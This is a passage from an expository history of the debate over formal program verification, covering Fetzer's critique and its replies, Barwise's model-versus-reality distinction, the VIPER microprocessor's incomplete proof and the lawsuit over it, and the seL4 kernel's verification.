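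Much of the disagreement disappeared once Fetzer separated the possible positions. In *Some Issues*, he rejects the claim that formal proofs can conclusively guarantee a program's performance, but accepts that they provide inconclusive evidence about it. He has no doubt that proof should be one of several methods of assessing software reliability, but denies that it should be the only one or even the principal one. Martin replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". Fetzer reports that Mark Ardis and David Gries, two of the ten, had also disowned the claim that proof should be the principal method when they debated him at a conference that year.

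Johnson was less satisfied. He objected to the word "inconclusive", because nothing conclusively guarantees a program's performance, least of all testing. A proof does let people conclude that the program contains no dumb coding errors.

Fetzer can fairly be criticized for applying his argument to proofs but not to tests. He wrote that a proof alone might be good enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy, because "We cannot know without testing the system." If knowledge requires certainty, we can't know after testing it either. Someone who tested the 32-bit summation program on every n from 0 to 65,535 would get only correct answers, but the answer for 65,536 would be negative. Paulson makes a similar point by imagining a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Trying to prove the program correct for 32-bit arithmetic would reveal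 the overflow at once, though tests would be more likely to reveal a faulty chip.

Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The people who maintain seL4, an operating system kernel with a correctness proof, still test it. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, and the kernel's speed. They even test some of the verified code, to confirm that its specification describes what they wanted.

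### A specification that is always true

Ladkin thinks Fetzer's conclusion is false and can be refuted in a few lines. In the post headed *Fetzer*, he explains that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. Some specifications are true whatever happens, such as that the program will either return 10 or not return 10. Logic alone proves that every program meets such a specification, including programs running on real machines. So people can prove at least one running program correct, and Ladkin says Fetzer missed this because he left specifications out of his argument.

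The counterexample had a poor reception. In a later message in the same discussion, Ladkin recalls presenting it at Newcastle and Ulm in the 1990s and submitting it to a journal, where a reviewer, John Dobson, didn't like it. It was never published. When Ladkin raised it again in *Scalability of Formal Methods* (2014), a discussion on the same mailing list, Patrick Graydon replied that nobody cares about a proof that a program "might do nothing or anything at all". Graydon was interested only in specifications that serve an engineering purpose.

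As set out above, Fetzer's argument is that no proof can guarantee anything about a running program. Ladkin's example of an always-true specification shows that this is too strong, because one exception, however dull, refutes a universal claim. The claim is easily repaired by saying instead that no proof can guarantee that a running program will meet a specification the machine could physically violate. If a flipped bit would violate the specification, somebody needs evidence that no bit will flip, and logic can't supply it. An always-true specification is an exception only because no event could violate it, which also makes it useless to engineers.

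Ladkin's complaint about specifications has more force for those that lie between the useless and the impossible. In another message from 2014, he insists that "correct" describes a relation between a program and a specification, so the answer can change with the specification. His own method of allowing for hardware failure shows how. Consider this specification for the summation program, for any n from 0 to 65,535:

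Either the program returns n(n + 1)/2, or the hardware is faulty.

With a proof of this, an owner whose computer returns the wrong sum for n = 100 knows to call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers. That is useful information about a physical machine, but it depends on defining "faulty" as departing from the chip's documented design. If "faulty" covered anything that leads to a wrong answer, the specification would always be true, and the owner would learn nothing from it.

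The owner can't tell from the proof how likely a fault is. Ladkin grants Fetzer's point that nobody can prove hardware correct, because "proofs aren't the kinds of things that apply to bits and pieces".

The remaining dispute was over the value of proofs that rest on assumptions about the hardware. At the 1990 debate, Fetzer quoted J Strother Moore, a leading developer of theorem-proving software, who had written of verified systems that "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Moore called this a startling claim. Fetzer said sarcastically that it should be welcome news to the commanders of cruise missiles. The "if" was exactly what worried him. Martin found the claim tautological, like saying that an engine will behave as predicted if its components behave as modeled. But such a claim can be false. On a 32-bit computer whose gates behave exactly as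 modeled, the summation program still returns a negative number for n = 65,536.

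## The defense of verification as applied mathematics

Moore's claim about gates is conditional, and engineers make the same kind of claim about bridges. Suppose a 10-tonne truck stops a quarter of the way across a bridge that rests on a support at each end. By the law of the lever, the nearer support carries 7.5 tonnes of the truck's weight and the farther one carries 2.5. This follows with certainty if the truck's whole weight acts at one point and the supports only hold the bridge up. Somebody has to inspect the actual bridge to find out whether these conditions hold, but nobody concludes that the calculation is worthless.

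The defenders of verification wanted people to judge proofs about programs as applied mathematics. In his 1989 draft, McCarthy called verification "just another branch of applied mathematics", with the same philosophical problems, "real or fake", as any other branch. Donald Good, one of the ten researchers who denounced Fetzer's article, had already worked out the comparison. His *Predicting Computer Behavior* (1988) starts from Ohm's law, by which the voltage across a metal conductor equals the current times the resistance. An engineer measures the current and the resistance, then multiplies them to predict the voltage accurately. The multiplication is pure mathematics, and measurement connects it with the conductor. Good argued that people can also write equations that predict what a digital computer will do, and then prove things about those equations.

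In 1990, Fetzer told Martin he had consistently maintained that verification could be a branch of applied mathematics. Calling it applied mathematics therefore settles little by itself. Its defenders also had to show that their equations fit real computers well enough to be worth the trouble.

### How closely a gate matches its equation

An AND gate is a small circuit with two inputs and one output. Its mathematical counterpart is a function that gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the letter that Barwise reports, Bevier, Michael Smith and Young admitted that physical gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but they thought the gap was small enough to make Fetzer's objections "inconsequential". They wrote that denying any relation between the gate and the function would mean denying that any mathematical model of reality could be useful, which would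 make physical science impossible.

This is a little unfair to Fetzer, who had allowed for proofs with premises about physical things and denied only that they were conclusive. But it is a good answer to the idea that verification has little use without a guarantee, since structural engineers have no guarantee either. Bevier, Smith and Young said the goal was "highly accurate predictions" about programs running on computers, and they classed verification as a physical science.

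Good showed what such a prediction could look like. He defined a function M(s, t, n) that starts with the machine in state s at time t and lists every state it passes through in the next n steps, together with the time of each. A state includes every bit that a machine-language program could observe. Somebody then chooses an acceptance test A, which gives "true" for acceptable behavior and "false" for anything else, and tries to prove that

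A(M(s, t, n)) = true

for every possible behavior of the machine.

This is stricter than a Hoare triple, which concerns only the values at the start and end of a program. Good gave the example of a radiation machine whose program shuts off the radiation when it stops, but only after the machine has killed someone. Testing every case is impractical even for small parts. Testing a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers on every possible pair would require 2⁶⁴ additions, which would take more than 58,000 years at ten million a second.

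Good also noticed one way in which programs are harder to trust than bridges. If the truck weighs 1 percent more than expected, its load on each support rises by 1 percent, and engineers can allow for this with a margin of safety. Digital systems lack this continuity, because changing one bit can completely change their behavior. In the 32-bit summation program, raising n by 1 turned the answer negative.

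This is a problem for the comparison with bridges. The usual excuse for an idealized model is that small errors in the assumptions lead to small errors in the result, and Barwise relies on it too, provided the world is "continuous enough". Programmers can't rely on it, so they need a model of the computer that is exactly right nearly all the time. Chip designers come close to giving them one. A gate treats one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0, so small disturbances disappear instead of adding up. While the voltages stay in those ranges, the function describes the gate's output exactly. This is probably the best reason to agree with Bevier, Smith and Young that the gap is small, although when a gate does fail, there is no limit to how wrong the result can be.

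### Proofs as evidence

The editor of *Communications of the ACM* invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the quarrel in perspective. By Barwise's account, they accused verification's supporters of overselling it, and Fetzer of confusing the reasons why something is so with the weaker reasons people have for believing it.

Dobson and Randell thought Fetzer had treated a proof as an explanation of why a program runs correctly, when it was only evidence that the program would. Similarly, a falling barometer gives people a reason to expect rain but doesn't make it rain. In their view, people can falsify the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly but can never prove it. A proof shows only that certain kinds of errors are impossible.

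The kinds of error a proof rules out depend on its assumptions, as the overflow in the summation program showed. Anyone deciding whether to trust a program therefore has to combine the proof with other evidence, such as tests and the chip's record in use.

Hoare eventually came to much the same view. In *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009), he wrote that his "basic mistake" had been to set up proof in opposition to testing, since both are ways of accumulating evidence. He had expected tests to become less effective as programs grew. He hadn't realized that tests also "test the programmer", and that a harsh testing regime soon persuades careless programmers to leave the profession. But he thought that tests could not protect against hackers, who look for flaws that no reasonable series of tests would reveal, and that finding those flaws requires analyzing the program's text.

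Nobody seems to have a good method for turning all this evidence into a degree of confidence. Ladkin reread Dobson and Randell's article in 2019 and praised them for distinguishing a program's properties from what people know about them. He said the literature still had no good guide to estimating confidence, and the best advice he knew was to "ask Peter Bishop", a specialist in software reliability.

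### What McCarthy thought a specification could cover

McCarthy listed several ways in which a verified program could still go wrong, and he had a remedy for most of them. The manual may describe the machine incorrectly, but people can verify the hardware design too. They can also verify the compiler. The program that checks the proofs may be faulty, but it is a single program, so it may deserve a great deal of human attention, and people can use it to check proofs about itself. McCarthy conceded that this last check isn't conclusive, but he thought a bug was unlikely to make the checker accept a false proof of its own correctness.

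The specification may also fail to describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy suggested redundant specifications, which state overlapping requirements so that one may rule out a wrong answer that another allows. In Smith's factoring example, a programmer who forgot to exclude 1 might still have written that both factors must be smaller than C, and the answer 1 and 14 would then have failed. This only works if the same oversight doesn't affect both requirements.

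McCarthy's main new idea concerned programs that interact with the outside world. He borrowed it from J. L. Austin and John Searle, philosophers who studied what people do with words. They distinguished commanding someone to leave from getting them to leave. By analogy, McCarthy called a specification "illocutionary" if it relates a program's inputs, outputs and internal data, and "perlocutionary" if it concerns the effects of the outputs.

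He imagined a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land and detects whether a plane has left the runway, whether it is too close to the one ahead, and whether its pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can clear a pilot to land, or tell one to slow down or follow another plane. An illocutionary specification might require the program to clear a plane to land only after its inputs show that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios and airplanes, obedient pilots, and the absence of planes that aren't using the system.

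McCarthy thought people could prove even this, within a mathematical theory of how pilots and airplanes behave. They might show that, if the theory is true and the program meets its illocutionary specification, the planes will land safely. This defense is more ambitious than the one about gates because it covers what people care about. But the proof then depends mostly on the theory of pilots, and McCarthy didn't explain where anyone would get it. He did name the lack of good ways to specify programs that interact with the world as one of the field's two main obstacles, along with the lack of better systems for computer-checked proofs.

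### The words "in any given environment"

Much of the argument was about the sentence that opens Hoare's 1969 paper. Hoare wrote that people can in principle deduce from a program's text the consequences of executing it "in any given environment", but Barwise quoted the sentence without those four words. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out the omission in a letter that Barwise printed in February 1990. Barwise admitted the mistake. He had copied the sentence from Fetzer's article without checking the original, and Fetzer told him that an ellipsis in earlier drafts had somehow disappeared.

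Hoare's toy machine, which has only the numbers 0 to 3, shows why the missing words matter. Suppose somebody runs the summation program with n = 3, so that the last pass has to add 3 and 3. The result depends on how the machine handles a sum that is too large, and Hoare described three possibilities:

- Under what he called strict interpretation, the sum doesn't exist and the program never finishes.
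- With a firm boundary, the machine uses the largest number it has, so the program returns 3.
- With wraparound, it returns 2.

With ordinary arithmetic it would return 6. The program's text is the same whichever arithmetic applies, so nobody can deduce the result from the text alone, but anyone who knows the arithmetic can do so easily. Hoare's claim is false unless the missing words are added. They supply a premise about the machine, which makes the claim ordinary applied mathematics.

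Dudley thought the philosophical quarrel had obscured real mathematical difficulties. One is that computers round their sums to a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A specification that only gives a formula to evaluate therefore doesn't determine a single correct result.

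What Hoare meant by "environment" is less clear. Dudley took it to mean the hardware and the systems software. Hoare's paper supports this reading, because he later suggests that programmers use "environment enquiries" to write programs that work on different machines. He probably wasn't thinking of the pilots and patients around the computer. Barwise replied that restoring the words leaves an ambiguity, since computer scientists use "environment" both for the physical setting in which a program runs and for an abstract mathematical object. If Hoare meant the physical setting, Fetzer was right that nobody can deduce what will happen. If he meant the mathematical object, people can deduce it, but the result is useful only to the extent that the object matches the physical setting.

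Dudley also objected to how Fetzer and Barwise had used a 1986 article in which Hoare declared that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions. They had left out the next part, which begins with "HOWEVER" in capitals. Hoare went on to call these statements general philosophical and moral principles and wrote that "all the actual evidence is against them". Dudley reasonably concluded that Hoare was describing what programming ought to become. The misquotations made Hoare look more extreme than he was, although he had given his critics some grounds by writing, for instance, that a proved program needs no tests.

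### Barwise on models and the things they model

Jon Barwise was a mathematical logician who edited a column on computers for the American Mathematical Society. In his September 1989 article, he traced much of the quarrel to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Mathematicians treat the two as identical all the time while they work, because their intuitions about the real thing help them find theorems. Barwise thought this was harmless as long as they remembered the difference once they had finished a proof. But he found that writers on verification often left it unclear whether their theorems were about a computer or a model of one.

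Barwise described two ways of applying mathematics. People can state axioms that seem true of the world, as Euclid did for lines and triangles, and deduce what follows. More often they take mathematical objects they already understand, such as numbers or sets, and use them to model something else. People can learn about the world from the theorems only if the axioms are true or the model fits. This usually can't be proved mathematically, but people can have good evidence for it. Sometimes the evidence is just that the model's predictions have been accurate so far. When people have built the thing themselves, as with a computer, they may also understand why the model fits.

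For this reason, Barwise thought the models used in program proofs were "in above average shape" by the standards of applied mathematics, and that a genuine proof was a fairly reliable sign that the program would do what its algorithm required. He was also not persuaded by Fetzer's point that a running program causes things to happen. Each copy of a program is a physical object, like a printed copy of a poem, but a proof concerns the abstract program that the copies share. People also know quite well how a copy makes a computer behave, so they can model that too. Barwise thought some of the defenders had conceded too much by treating verification as a science instead of mathematics. They had given up the mathematical method so that they could still claim to be talking about real machines. He thought they could have proved theorems about the model and argued separately that it fits the machines.

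Barwise accused Fetzer of committing the same fallacy about proofs. Fetzer took formal proofs to be the real ones and the proofs in journals to be sketches of them. Barwise answered that people had been writing proofs for thousands of years before logicians invented formal ones, and that a formal proof is itself a model of a proof and leaves some things out. Mathematicians often prove one case and observe that the others follow by symmetry, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for this, so he feared that a proof checker might reject the clearest proof of a program. This has been less of a problem than he feared, because people can use symmetry in a modern proof assistant if they also prove that the cases are symmetrical.

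He had several answers to De Millo and colleagues' complaint that program proofs are too long and boring to check. Programming languages were improving in ways that made proofs easier, and programmers could also make them easier by planning for verification from the start. Computers could help reject bad proofs. He added that program proofs rarely need much ingenuity, and that a program is suspect if its proof does. That seems too strict, since it would make Maurer's 11-line sorting program suspect even though it is correct.

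### Program correctness and computer system correctness

So far, Barwise mostly sided with the defenders, but he thought that they and Fetzer had been arguing about the easier half of the problem. He distinguished program correctness, which means that a program carries out a given algorithm, from computer system correctness, which means that the machine carries out the intended task in the real world. People who verify programs ask about the first. "Who really gives a damn", he asked, whether a program correctly computes an algorithm if it is the wrong algorithm? A full proof would also have to show that the algorithm does the job, relative to a model of the environment. Barwise credited this point to Brian Cantwell Smith.

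People seldom tried to prove this, and Barwise thought they lacked good models for it. Many bugs in working programs arise because the builders failed to anticipate some situation or use, not because they made programming errors. A good model of a user might have to include what she believes about the program, what she wants it to do, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately. By comparison, he wrote, modeling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake". He thought the problem was worst in air traffic control and SDI, where a mismatch might do so much damage that nobody would be left to correct the model.

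Barwise's distinction resembles McCarthy's. An airport program could meet its illocutionary specification and planes could still collide because a pilot misheard an instruction. McCarthy was more hopeful than Barwise about theories of pilots, but neither described a practical way to include the environment in a proof.

Engineers have since developed some. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, describes one called the four-variable model. In the case of a traffic light, the monitored variables M might be the positions of the vehicles, and the controlled variables C the colors of the lights. The computer has no direct access to either. It receives inputs I from sensors and sends outputs O to the lamps. The developers write down how these are related:

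- NAT describes how the environment behaves, such as how fast vehicles cross the intersection.
- IN describes how the sensors turn M into I.
- SOF describes how the program turns I into O.
- OUT describes how the lamps turn O into C.
- REQ is the requirement, such as that traffic from one direction has left before traffic from another gets a green light.

The developers then try to prove that NAT, IN, SOF and OUT together imply REQ. A proof about the program alone concerns only SOF. NAT, IN and OUT are premises about the world, and they may be false. If the developers write in IN that every vehicle triggers a sensor, the proof may be valid even though the sensor misses Smith's cyclist and leaves him waiting at a red light. But because the assumption is written down, a traffic engineer who knows about bicycles can object to it.

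Jackson does not expect anyone to describe the environment perfectly. In his example of a hotel elevator, the part of the program that provides ordinary service has to assume that the motor moves the car and that the sensors detect when it reaches a floor. The part that guards against accidents can't assume this, because the cable might snap or a sensor might stick. So the developers need two contradictory models of the same elevator. This is evidence against Barwise's hope for one reliable model of the environment, but it also means that a model can be useful for one purpose even when it is false for another.

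### Where the two sides still differed

Since absolute guarantees were impossible, the remaining disagreement was partly about how good the models were. Philosophy can't settle this, because the answer depends on how often a particular chip fails and how much harm a failure would do. For a model of the environment, it also depends on whether the system deals with an enemy or with something engineers know well, such as an elevator.

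They also did not agree on who should check the models. Dijkstra had described the specification as a firewall. Inside it, as Jackson explains, computer scientists prove that the program meets the specification, and outside it, engineers make sure that the specification is the right one. This division of labor is sensible, but both groups can miss the same mistake, because the programmers may never have seen the intersection and the traffic engineers may not be able to read the formula that describes it.

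Finally, they disagreed about what the word "proved" may suggest to people who have never read the assumptions. Henry Spencer (1986), in *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)*, objected to Hoare's statement that mathematical proof is "technically, a completely reliable method" of ensuring that programs are correct. Spencer, who worked at the University of Toronto, thought proofs were valuable for finding errors, but he wrote that he would not fly on an airliner if the team behind its flight-control software claimed complete confidence in such a method. Some people did have such confidence. Ladkin recalls that Dobson and Randell's article includes a story about a teacher who suggested that programs developed by the right method need no testing.

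Dudley pointed out that someone might predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove that the satellite will be in a certain place at a certain time. Bevier, Smith and Young make a similarly modest claim when they write of highly accurate predictions. "Proved correct" is shorter and sounds better in an advertisement, but a customer can't tell from it which assumptions the proof depends on.

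## The VIPER chip as a test of what "proved correct" meant

John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed the VIPER microprocessor (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defense laboratory in Malvern. Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, wrote that computer control could in principle prevent many accidents caused by human error, but that computers were not yet reliable enough to put in charge of human lives. VIPER was supposed to be reliable enough, and one advertisement of the late 1980s promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

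*New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip," and *Electronics Weekly* called it failsafe, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), a sociologist's account of this and other technical disputes.

The designers kept the chip simple so that people could reason about it. It had few instructions and no interrupts, the signals that make most processors pause one task to handle another. It stopped when it encountered an illegal instruction, an arithmetic overflow or a memory that took too long to respond. VIPER should therefore stop when it runs the 32-bit summation program with n = 65,536, instead of returning a negative number.

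### Four descriptions of one chip

With the methods of the 1980s, nobody could prove directly that a circuit of logic gates carried out VIPER's instructions. So the team planned to describe the chip at four levels and prove that each agreed with the one above it:

- The top level is a function that takes the contents of the memory and of the registers a programmer can see, and gives their contents after one instruction.
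- The major-state level divides each instruction into steps, such as fetching it, reading from memory and doing the arithmetic.
- The block level describes the chip's main components, such as the instruction decoder, partly in formulas and partly in a drawing.
- The gate level is the circuit from which the manufacturers make the chip.

By the time of the lawsuit over VIPER, only the link between the top level and the major-state level had been formally proved. Cullyer first proved it with pencil and paper in three weeks. The laboratory then hired researchers at Cambridge University to repeat the proof with HOL, a proof assistant developed there. According to MacKenzie, the HOL proof took six person-months and more than a million inference steps.

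The machine-checked version of the proof showed that a statement Cullyer had proved was false. Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) gives an example of the errors. When VIPER fetches an instruction, it has to check that the instruction is legal, but the major-state description made it check the previous one. The proof succeeded after the Cambridge researchers corrected the descriptions.

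### A proof that did not depend on the arithmetic

Avra Cohn, who completed this proof, argues in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that it wasn't enough to usefully call VIPER "verified". The proof didn't cover the arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that adds, subtracts, shifts and compares numbers.

The top level and the major-state level represented the ALU by the same expression. Suppose the top level specifies that an add instruction puts ALU(add, a, m) into a register, where a is the register's old value and m is a number from memory. The major-state machine fetches the instruction, reads m, and then puts ALU(add, a, m) into the register. The proof has to show that the right numbers reach the ALU and that the result goes to the right place. Both levels then give the same expression, so the proof doesn't have to work out what ALU(add, a, m) is. The same proof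 would have worked even if the expression had been defined to subtract when it should add.

### The block level

The proof was much harder at the block level, where the arithmetic comes in. The designers had written formulas for what happens inside each block, but only the drawing showed how the blocks connect, and HOL can't be used to reason about a drawing. Cohn had to combine the two into one formal description, guessing some details from the names of the lines and notes in the text. She then had to derive what the machine it described does to its registers for every type of instruction.

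Cohn completed that derivation, which MacKenzie puts at more than 7 million steps. Nobody completed the remaining step, which was to show that these results are the ones the top level requires. *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) reported in May 1988 that the work was unfinished. It was left that way because resources were limited, completing the proof promised little of research interest, and HOL had no library of facts about strings of bits.

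Brock and Hunt use addition to show what was missing. At the top level, VIPER extends two 32-bit words to 33 bits by copying the leftmost bit of each, adds them, and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. At the block level, it adds the two words without extending them and again keeps the last 32 bits.

These give the same answer. Copying a leftmost 0 changes nothing, and copying a leftmost 1 adds 2³² to the value of the word. So the two sums can differ only by a multiple of 2³², which doesn't affect the last 32 bits. This is easy to show on paper, but the Cambridge group would have had to build up the necessary facts in HOL first. For some other operations, the correspondence was much less clear. Cohn gave the results to the designers, who looked them over and found no obvious errors.

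### The gates

The designers checked the gates against the blocks by simulation, using a method they called intelligent exhaustion. Simulating a circuit on every possible input amounts to a proof, and the method makes this more practical by marking some inputs as unknown. For example, an AND gate with 32 inputs outputs 1 only if all of them are 1. Testing every combination would take about 4.3 billion patterns, but with unknowns, 33 are enough. One pattern is all 1s. Each of the others has a 0 in one place and unknowns everywhere else, since a single 0 makes the output 0 whatever the other inputs are.

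This method is as good as a proof if the patterns cover every case. The team said it also found errors in the early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But Brock and Hunt pointed out that VIPER needed more than 6,000 patterns, and nobody had proved that they covered every case.

Arithmetic was again the hardest part. The number of patterns needed to check the carry from an adder roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a 32-bit adder needs about 268 million times as many as a 4-bit one. The team divided the arithmetic-logic unit into eight 4-bit slices and checked them one at a time. They relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the claim that the slices work correctly together.

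The simulations and the higher-level proofs also used different languages, a hardware language called ELLA for the simulations and logic for the proofs. People had translated the block descriptions from one to the other by hand, and no theory existed for proving the translation correct. Even if the simulations and proofs had both been complete, they would have concerned two different descriptions of the blocks.

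### Wrong specifications and working chips

Some of the problems Cohn found would have affected a complete proof as well. The top-level specification and the major-state description both contained fairly minor errors. The manufactured chips had none of these errors. The manufacturers were already building the chips when the Cambridge work began, and they seem to have worked from different design documents.

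The mistake in the description didn't affect the chips, but this also meant there was no guarantee that the description's good qualities carried over to them. It is also a clear case of what Smith called relative consistency, since the descriptions could disagree with each other while the chip was fine.

Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines when first formalizing the block diagram. The results deduced from this description looked plausible, and the mistake was found much later, during what Cohn calls an unsystematic inspection. HOL could not have caught it, so Cohn suggested having the designers read the formal version, since they would know which lines went where.

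The top level also omitted external resets and the chip's ability to stop waiting for a memory that has failed. Cohn therefore had to assume that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction and that the waiting time never ran out. Even a complete block-level proof under these assumptions would not have ruled out incorrect resets, which matter in a processor for nuclear plants. Cohn worried that advertisements would leave out the assumptions listed in the formal theorem.

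Cohn concluded that nobody can verify a device or an intention, because verification only compares two descriptions, a specification of what was intended and a model of the device. Smith described a version of the gap between the intention and the specification, and Fetzer described the gap between the model and the chip.

Cohn, who disclaimed any expertise in reliability, also guessed that this kind of correctness contributed relatively little to the safety of real systems. Staff training, communication and mechanical parts seemed to matter more in catastrophes, which is close to Barwise's point about computer system correctness. Cohn explicitly limited the guess to the state of research at the time and still wanted more verification.

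### The review for NASA

NASA commissioned an independent review from Computational Logic, a company in Texas. The reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, were colleagues of J Strother Moore, whose claim about gates Fetzer had mocked. Hunt had designed and verified his own microprocessor. They were not opposed to proof, though MacKenzie points out that their company could be seen as a rival of the VIPER team.

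They concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". It had been verified only in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking.

They particularly criticized the top level's treatment of arithmetic. A 32-bit word is a row of bits, and programmers decide what number it represents. A row of 32 ones means 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned number, but −1 under the usual convention for signed numbers. VIPER's specification defined addition as an operation on rows of bits, without defining which signed number a row represents.

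Now suppose a programmer wants to prove that a VIPER program adds two signed numbers. The proof needs a fact like this one:

Suppose the chip adds two words and puts the result in a third. If the overflow signal is off, the number represented by the third word is the sum of the numbers represented by the first two.

The programmer would also want to know that the overflow signal comes on only when a + b doesn't fit in 32 bits. Brock and Hunt point out that neither fact can be proved from the top-level specification, because it never connects words with signed numbers. Anyone trying to prove the summation program correct on VIPER would get stuck at the instruction s := s + i. The chip may still add correctly, and the specification may contain no errors. But programmers are supposed to be able to rely on a specification, and even with a perfect proof that the gates met this one, they couldn't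 have proved much about their programs.

Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote the foreword to the review and took the criticism well. He said the team was confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. He also agreed with Fetzer in part, saying that nobody is strictly justified in claiming a proof of a physical device, since devices wear out and break and their behavior ultimately depends on physics.

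The team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right. A later version, the VIPER 1A, could run in pairs that compared their results and halted if they disagreed. Kershaw explained that running chips in pairs complements a proof, because two chips with the same design fault may fail together. The designers had avoided the Titanic effect that De Millo and colleagues warned about, whatever the advertisements may have suggested to customers.

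### What more work could repair

Most of the gaps in the VIPER proof were unfinished work, so they are not good evidence for Smith's or Fetzer's arguments. *Formal verification of VIPER's ALU* (Wong, 1993) reports a completed HOL proof that two levels of the arithmetic-logic unit agree on all thirteen of its operations. The designers had already rechecked the lower levels in August 1989, using a better tool that depended less on people choosing the right patterns. The tool confirmed everything except the circuits that compare a pair of chips, which had too many inputs for it to handle.

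A proof could in principle have covered even the missing reset. The specification of the FM8502, a processor developed by Hunt's group, included an extra input for unpredictable events such as resets and slow responses from memory. This let its verifiers prove that the processor behaved correctly however long the memory took. They had also proved theorems connecting the hardware's operations with ordinary integers, and they used a single logic from the gates up to a compiler. VIPER's designers knew what their top level omitted, but in the mid-1980s they did not feel confident enough to try a more ambitious method.

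The case also gives little support to the prediction that nobody could trust proofs too long to read. The million-step proof turned out to be more reliable than the three-week proof that a person could follow.

More work could not have shown that the top-level specification expressed what the designers wanted, or that a particular chip matched the gate-level circuit. Only these two gaps bear on the arguments of Smith and Fetzer, and VIPER supports both men. The interchanged line names also show, though neither man emphasized it, that the same kind of gap can open in the middle of a proof, wherever someone has to turn a drawing into a formula.

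### The lawsuit over a word

The designers described their work more carefully than its sellers did, but not always carefully enough. In a paper written at the end of 1986, they said they had used formal methods to prove that the gates conformed to the top-level specification, but they also made clear that part of the proof was still under construction. A promotional article from 1988 dropped that qualification and said the gate-level design "has been proven to conform". Cohn thought this claim could be called false, depending on what "proven" meant, because nobody had done a formal proof at or near the gate level.

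Charter Technologies, a small company in Worcester, had bought rights to sell VIPER technology. Its first customer outside the military was Teknis, an Australian company building a control system for railway signals and crossings. In July 1990, according to a Computer Weekly article relayed in Windley's *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (1990), Teknis was threatening to sue both Charter and the Ministry of Defence for misrepresentation. Charter said it hadn't seen Cohn's May 1988 report until mid-1989. The ministry said the dispute was about how to interpret the words.

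In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, which the ministry vigorously contested. In May, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, a minister said that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but that no one had found an error in its design and that it had been more rigorously tested than any other microprocessor on the market. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

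It is hard to say how much of Charter's loss came from the word "proof". MacKenzie notes that VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses, and that customers preferred familiar chips, even ones with known bugs. In 1988 a minister expected the chip to go into critical defense equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988), but as of May 1991 the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system.

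After the suit collapsed, Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, defended the claim that VIPER had been proved correct. He argued that if only formal, machine-checked derivations count, then most of mathematics is "unproven and unprovable". Engineers and mathematicians manage with less formal proofs, and he thought VIPER's designers could too.

Thomas's argument doesn't justify the advertisements, although he was right about mathematics. According to Cohn, the designers had understood verification to mean a complete formal proof. Even an informal proof has to cover every case, and nobody had shown by any standard that the 6,000 patterns did. In April 1991, the ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software that distinguished a "Formal Proof" from a "Rigorous Argument", the kind that mathematicians publish. The ministry preferred the formal kind. Cullyer's pencil-and-paper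 proof was of the less formal kind, and its conclusion was false.

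## Where software with a correctness proof still fails

De Millo and colleagues had predicted that verification was bound to fail, and when the VIPER dispute ended in 1991, supporters of verification had few finished proofs of practical systems to show. Engineers have since put software with correctness proofs into cars and aircraft, and others have searched such software for bugs. The failures of this software are better evidence for judging the old arguments than anything available at the time.

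### A kernel and a compiler

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a bug in it can crash the whole computer. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. The designers of the seL4 kernel moved device drivers, file systems and networking out of it, leaving about 10,000 lines. On July 29, 2009, they finished a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that verifying 8,500 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools.

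At 250 working days a year, this comes to about 3 lines of C a day, no faster than the 1980s estimate of 2 to 6. At the same rate, the 10 million lines expected for SDI would have taken about 13,000 person-years.

Even that is probably too low, because Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If engineers can divide a system into ten equal, independent modules, each takes a hundredth of the effort needed for the whole system, so the total falls to a tenth. Maurer's 1979 argument about subroutines relied on the same kind of division. Dividing the system didn't help much with seL4, because its parts depend heavily on each other.

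The team has since proved that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code, so users of the versions this proof covers don't have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a program can't change or read another program's data without permission. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that the proof about changing data took a twentieth as much effort as the original, because the team could reason about the specification without looking at the C code. The first proof made the later one easier, whereas De Millo and colleagues had complained that one program proof had no necessary connection with the next.

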